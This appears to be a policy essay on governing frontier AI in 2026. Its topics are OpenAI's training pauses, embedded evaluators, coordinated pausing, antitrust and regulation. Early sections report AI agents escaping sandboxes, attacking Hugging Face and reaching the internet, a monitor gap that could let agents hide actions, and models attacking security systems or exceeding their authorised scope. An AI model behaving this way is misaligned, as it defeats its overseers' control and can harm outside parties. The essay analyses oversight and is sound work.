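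According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was of the highest priority, they took five times as long as the August rule allowed. Nothing serious seems to have happened in that time, but a more capable agent with worse aims could have done a lot of harm.

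OpenAI stopped that run for good. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws before ending the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October.

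The eleven-day pause was useful, since the search found much more than the one gap that had caused it. But OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before the announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

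Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

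The shelving is the best evidence that a company's own tests can stop a product, because no accident with the model had forced OpenAI to act. It also shows that a good result for one model is little assurance about the next. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far. When OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems if they could not solve a task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and the original Astra never did.

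All these halts were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. In Gan's scenario for three developers, the dangerous period lasts 51 months longer under a common rule than in a race. Gan's figures are rough, but the gap is very large. The events of 2026 therefore show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to, but they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a long delay.

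### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders cannot judge decisions like these from a company's announcements, so Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, calling it "employee-like access".

The earlier outside review of the Hugging Face attack made the need obvious. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had six days on site in all. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as much worse than a human researcher's.

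On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models work covertly against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

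Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models, saved copies from different points in training, training data and records of flagged behaviour. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

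A further restriction, which thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it makes it harder for a company to conceal that it is withholding a fact.

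The four organisations have much less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

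OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Starting small is reasonable for a new and sensitive practice, and three of these organisations depend on their reputation for honest testing. But the company promised employee-like access in September and delivered something else in November, when public attention had faded a little. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

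Even full access would not let assessors stop anything. They report to the public after OpenAI has checked for confidential material, though Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If Apollo found that a model was sabotaging its monitors, it could tell OpenAI and later publish the finding, but OpenAI would still decide whether to halt the run. The assessors' influence depends on someone outside the company being able to act on their reports.

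### Employees who see a danger

Staff usually know about a problem before any assessor does, but companies have sometimes discouraged them from speaking about it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press exposed it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors each quarter. It may not punish staff for taking such concerns to the authorities. These protections took effect in January 2026, but they cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety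 incidents. An engineer who builds training environments and notices an open internet connection might not be covered.

An embedded evaluator could have filled part of this gap, since it is easier to mention a worry to someone in the same office than to file a formal report. But under OpenAI's terms, if an employee the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that doesn't help someone who wants to remain anonymous. Staff will also have noticed that the company fired its contact for outside evaluators. OpenAI may have fired him for reasons unrelated to his views on safety, but employees deciding whether to speak up can't be sure.

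### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight voluntary commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

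The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies on a range of safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C.

Both exercises rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so the scores are better at showing which companies explain their practices than which are safe. A zero for protecting model weights may mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but keeps the details secret. High scores are just as ambiguous. OpenAI had the best record in the White House study about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and at that point nobody outside the company could have known that its monitoring did not cover all training and testing with tools.

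### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026 and planned to start trading on Nasdaq in November. It submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the planned sale at roughly $100 billion and the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the public would buy about 5% to 7% of the company.

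New shareholders will have little direct power over Anthropic. The founders' special share outvotes everyone else combined on most matters. The trust still elects most of the board, so an impatient fund can't replace Dario Amodei for delaying a model. Anthropic is better protected against this than an ordinary listed company.

The directors' legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit also stays the same, and courts rarely second-guess a balance that informed and disinterested directors have struck. But listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue over that balance. Shareholders in a private company need 2% of the shares to sue, which would be $30 billion worth of Anthropic at the lower valuation, while those in a listed company need only $2 million worth. They could sue over too much caution as easily as too little, and the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue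 unless they own shares.

Disclosure is a clearer gain. Anthropic had to spend about 94 pages of its prospectus on risks, including warnings that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure and that its models may take harmful actions on their own. A company faces legal penalties for misleading investors about such risks, but not for publishing an overoptimistic blog post.

The incentives are more worrying than the duties. By thezvi's count, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, which is almost twelve years of revenue at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026 ($17 billion). The commitments fall due over an unknown number of years, and the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could easily afford a pause of a few weeks. A year's pause would be much harder to afford, because the bills would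 continue without income from new models. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burns through billions.

After a stock market listing, caution can also lower the company's share price from day to day. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the pressure for profits as a test of the company's founding commitment. Employees feel that pressure directly, because much of their wealth is in shares they can eventually sell. The founders would also need employees' votes to overrule the trust. If the trustees tried to force a long and expensive halt against the founders' wishes, employees would cast the deciding votes on a halt from which they stood to lose money.

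## Cooperation between rival developers

Anthropic tells investors that slowing down only helps if the whole industry does it. In September 2026 its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed. Within a week, four consumers sued all four companies. Developers who want to hold back together therefore need a pause that none of them can easily abandon and that competitors can legally agree to.

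### Four ways to pause together

The most detailed design comes from *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software flaws or to help develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the failed model, investigates it and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

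This kind of pause differs from a general moratorium because a specific finding triggers it. The Future of Life Institute called for a general six-month moratorium on training runs by all developers in 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

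Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Shared auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes other developers pause | Public pressure after a failed test | Notice from the developer whose model failed | Notice from the auditor | Notice from a regulator |
| Who takes part | Any developer that gives in to the pressure | Developers that sign the contract | Developers that hire the auditor | Every developer the law covers |
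| Who decides when work restarts | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |
| Who enforces the pause | Nobody | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The auditor | The regulator, through fines |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. A developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models stay below the danger threshold. A single company that ignores the pressure to pause might be enough to cause severe harm. Rivals will also probably want to restart before the company whose model failed a test does. OpenAI's halts in 2026 were voluntary, and its rivals were not obliged to stop as well.

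A pausing agreement adds a contract, an outside tester and an arbitrator for disputes. But in many countries it is hard to force a company to keep a contractual promise, so a developer could keep working and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue, though they doubt that developers would sign. In a variant, pausing would be a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

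Alaga and Schuett see the shared auditor as the best compromise between what would be effective and what companies might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and its access to the models would let it check compliance to some extent. However, its judgement calls could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars, and they might accept this only if their main competitors did too. If each company chose its own auditor, the thresholds would be harder to align, and a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

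In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only METR (then called ARC Evals) could do this job. METR's current work inside OpenAI gives it no power to halt a training run there, let alone at a rival.

A legal duty to pause would produce the highest compliance, and it is the only version of the pause that gives a democratic government a say. But legislation takes time, companies may lobby for weaker rules, and a government that favours the industry may expect its regulator to be lenient.

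None of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme specifies what result counts as a failure, or how similar a rival's model must be to the one that failed before its developer has to stop. A developer that wanted to continue could easily argue that its model had a different design. A pause may also end in a sudden jump in capabilities if developers spend it improving their methods on small models and then apply all the improvements to large ones at once. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, and the events of 2026 have added none, because nobody has tried a coordinated pause.

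### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic took up the idea in June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. It wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. According to Felstead, Anthropic's proposal requires several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

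This went further than the remarks Hassabis and Amodei had made in January, because Anthropic was asking for checks that would also apply to itself. But the offer required little of Anthropic, since nobody had built a system for such checks.

In July, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government, rather than their employers, to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. This is a narrower request than a general pause. The statement is evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that race models describe, although senior staff also have an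 interest in blaming competition for their companies' speed.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, he warned that within six to twelve months an AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

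For the second step, Amodei wanted help from the US government. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials could mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

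The heads of the other large developers replied within days:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post. Two days later he said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).
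- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public on 12 September.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as another ETV Bharat report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), describes.

On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

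None of these public replies meets the conditions Anthropic set in June. They don't specify what would trigger a slowdown, when it would end or who would adjudicate, and Altman's only specific promise was about evaluators. Zuckerberg's position is the easiest to carry out, because a company can delay its own model without asking anyone. But if Meta stays out of a joint slowdown, the companies that join will still worry about losing ground to Meta.

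### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Felstead worries that a coordinated pause takes the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, evidence that the pause prevented a catastrophe would not be a defence.

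The companies might still have trouble under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

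One reasonable reply is that a catastrophe caused by AI could harm people everywhere who never bought anything from the developer, whereas a badly designed bridge mostly harms people in one place, and its owner can sue the engineer. For reasons of this kind, Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results. But a company's lawyers have to consider that testing this in court could mean years of litigation and triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

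The legal risk also depends on the version of the scheme. Voluntary pausing and a legal duty to pause both carry little risk, because the first involves no agreement and a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring. The pausing agreement carries the most risk. With a shared auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the auditor, which is easier to defend, but a failed test at one company still reduces the output of another. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the problem, but Felstead, who specialises in antitrust, is less sure.

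A pause is more likely to hold if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, checks and penalties. But each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce this legal risk, such as reporting a failed test without mentioning any plan to pause, and not retaliating against companies that stay out. These steps would also make a pause easier to ignore.

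Developers with a US antitrust waiver would still be subject to EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the big developers all sell in Europe.

### The consumers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and so making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

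Stan reports that the plaintiffs' complaint consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They trace the start of the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

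The plaintiffs argue that the companies took an illegal "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake or object to a company slowing down on its own. According to ETV Bharat, they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, on the public record, is the evidence of an agreement. Altman endorsed a general aim and promised to admit evaluators, who do not limit anyone's output. Musk's three words do not commit SpaceXAI to anything specific. Lehane confirmed several weeks of joint work, which will help the plaintiffs more because a court could order the companies to disclose what they discussed. His confirmation wouldn't help much against SpaceXAI, which he did not mention.

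The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement made the products worse. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, and the plaintiffs accept decisions of that kind. The decision might look like the result of an agreement because it came soon after the essay.

The case was still at the procedural stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October. The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether the law would forbid it.

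The same four companies and Meta now face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. In November, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to bar all five from further developing their most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. If the nonprofits won, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since each company would be obeying a court. But they are asking for far more than the companies have ever offered.

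### Waivers, guidance and the case against both

The government could protect cooperation on safety in several ways, of varying scope. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They had already opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors when Felstead wrote in June. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, and the department replies in a business review letter. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

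These tools show companies what federal agencies intend to do, but they don't bind private plaintiffs. A favourable letter might have influenced the judge in the consumers' case, but it would not have stopped the consumers from suing. If Amodei wants protection from such lawsuits, his "narrow waiver" will probably have to come from Congress. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, preferably one that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, but also the least likely in the near term.

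Supporters of special antitrust protection point out that legal uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Alaga and Schuett note that governments have granted antitrust exemptions in other industries on matters of public importance.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject a formal exemption for cooperation to slow down or coordinate new capabilities. The Chamber, a business lobby, put the question to them in November. The most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance would help. One expert recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another wanted guidance because they thought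 that allowing agencies to trade competition against safety might contradict the *Professional Engineers* ruling and could invite many other exceptions. The Chamber doesn't say how many people answered, so the responses are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an exemption "a ruse". There are good grounds for suspicion, whatever Amodei's motives, because the leading companies have a reason to write rules that bind everyone. If they all slow down by the same amount, they keep their lead over smaller competitors for longer only if those competitors have to slow down too. Alaga and Schuett add that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. They recommend open testing and whistleblower protection as remedies.

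Altman is right that the companies can start cooperating on evaluators and safety research without an antitrust exemption, but an agreement on pace without one would be much riskier. Guidance seems enough for cooperation that leaves each company free to set its own pace. A legal requirement would be a better way to slow development, because it would remove most of the antitrust risk, bind companies that refuse to join and leave the decision with a public authority.

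### Sharing incidents and test methods

Companies can cooperate without limiting what anyone builds. They can warn each other about accidents, compare ways of testing models, or report flaws in the software they use to isolate those models. A court would be much less likely to treat such cooperation as an output limit. Sharing release dates, prices or the abilities of unreleased models is riskier, because competitors could use that information to coordinate their business.

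Rival developers already cooperate in some ways. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for signs of misaligned behaviour and published what they found. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document on internal controls and outside audits that also has a clause on regular meetings between companies.

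Warnings about accidents are probably the most valuable kind. Meta and Anthropic made similar errors in their test set-ups, and an early warning can prevent a mistake that several companies would otherwise make independently. Regular reports on internal models could also help with restraint, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on noticing a breach in time. Antitrust lawyers would worry most about these reports, which is a good reason to send them to an auditor or a regulator instead of competitors.

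Test methods are harder to share well. If every company uses the same tests, their results are easier to compare and they can set a shared threshold. But a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it less dangerous. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test data private, which again works better if an outside organisation holds it. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which support for companies scrutinising each other averaged only 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents who worked at AI companies averaged 1.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

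Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about accidents. The nonprofits' complaint describes incidents in which models escaped from test environments, and the public knows about several such incidents because the developers disclosed them. A company that shares a candid report with its rivals risks having it used as evidence in court. Limited legal protection for incident reports would reduce that risk, and would be much easier to justify than letting rivals agree on the pace of development.

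## What governments can require of developers

A voluntary scheme does not bind developers that don't join, and rivals that agree to slow down risk an antitrust suit. A law can deal with both problems. It can require anything from publishing a document to withdrawing a model that people already use. Most AI laws in force are near the mild end of that range. But in June 2026 the US government used one of the strongest powers available when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, and it did not explain its concern in detail.

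### Six powers, from mildest to strongest

| Power | What the state learns | Who decides | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer writes about its safety policy and tests | The developer, within a legal minimum | A fine for a missing or false statement |
| Incident reporting | That something has gone wrong | The developer first judges whether an event counts | Whether the event met the legal definition |
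| Outside audit | Whether the developer follows its own rules or a common standard | An auditor, often one the developer picks and pays | The findings, usually before anyone publishes them |
| Testing before release | What a model can do before the public gets it | Testers report, and the developer still decides on release | The test method and the reading of the results |
| Licensing | Whatever the regulator wants to see before it gives permission | The regulator | A refusal, while the model waits |
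| Halt or withdrawal | Nothing new | A regulator, a minister or a court | The order, usually after obeying it |

Giving officials stronger powers over a model doesn't automatically give them better information about it. For example, an official who can switch off a model but has no right to test it must act on rumour or on what the company chooses to tell them.

Governments rarely require AI developers to hold a licence. China comes closest, since companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a generative AI service to the public. A company can still train a model and use it internally without doing either.

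### Disclosure and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes a whistleblower channel, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

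New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also counts Illinois SB 315, from early 2026, as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Most categories in California's definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have met that definition. A shorter deadline wouldn't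 have helped much, because OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

Two federal bills would go further. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve internal use. Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. This trigger is sensible because such a model may never reach customers, and the government would otherwise learn about it late or not at all.

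### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

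The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model or its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

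Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. They also have a right to be heard before they are fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. thezvi reports in *The Week in AI Governance* that in 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to signing it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The act still binds Meta, which has to prove its compliance another way.

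On paper, the EU has the most complete powers over frontier models of any democratic government, because it has the right to examine a model as well as the power to withdraw it. These powers are only a few months old. Their main gap is that they apply only to models on the European market. An American company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own offices is mostly outside these powers, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during that kind of internal work.

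### Who audits the auditors

Even when an audit is compulsory, the auditor may have a conflict of interest because it wants the client to hire it again. Two California bills from 2025 approach this problem differently. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose which body to use, and certification would give developers a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would keep a public register and take complaints about misconduct.

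SB 813 encourages developers to seek an audit without requiring one, but it also gives them a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A register like AB 1405's makes bad auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't specify how strict an audit should be. The two ideas would work better together, with the state setting a minimum standard and removing certifiers that fall below it.

### Reviews before release

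In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to review AI models before release. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren sees the order as a change for an administration that had resisted regulating AI. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the order tells the National Security Agency to work with other agencies on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and qualifies for review.

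Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it, but also makes it hard for them to dispute a result. That difficulty matters little while participation is voluntary, because a company can decline to take part. Just Security considers voluntary participation the order's main flaw, since the order cannot bind unwilling developers.

Amodei published his proposal the same month. He had supported transparency laws when the risks were still hard to specify, and now thinks that they are clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. His plan has these parts:

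- A qualified third party tests every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or deter a release if those tests indicate unacceptable risk. It can use this power only for the four areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
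- The testers are either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers protect their model weights, test their own security and promptly report serious incidents in the four areas.

Amodei would also let the government reverse a release. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but advises against writing them yet.

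The aviation comparison is weakened by the lack of detailed standards for loss of control like those aircraft inspectors rely on, which engineers built up over decades of accident investigations. Amodei sees a danger in writing rules too early. He says Anthropic's own safety policy taught him that a rigid list can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that matter very little.

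The FAA's own record is the other weakness. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that this arrangement created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. An American AI regulator that relied on private testers could easily repeat the mistake, and other countries could catch it only if they could test the models too.

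The power to block releases that Amodei proposed would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models responsible had not been released. A regulator would need some right to inspect models during development, which is closer to the embedded evaluators he proposed in September.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

Trump chose the voluntary White House Accord, which he signed with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. He explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the law requires such agreements to be effective, verifiable, and both monitorable and enforceable. The table applies those criteria to each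 clause of the accord, using the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls on capabilities and alignment, so that models do not hack | Aims at the right failures, but each company decides what "robust" means | Hardly, as the clause contains no measure | The company monitors itself |
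| An internal team that checks the controls | Only if the team can stop a run, which the clause doesn't mention | Outsiders can confirm that a team exists | Management oversees it |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Potentially the most useful clause, depending on the auditor's access | Yes, if someone publishes the results, which the clause doesn't require | The auditor can monitor but has no power to compel |
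| An independent board committee that receives the reports | Depends on whether directors can overrule executives | Outsiders can confirm its members and meetings | Directors' ordinary legal duties apply |
| Regular meetings on standards | Only if the companies adopt strict standards | Yes | No penalty for staying away |
| Laws may make sense "over time" | Not until Congress acts | Nothing to check | Nothing to enforce |

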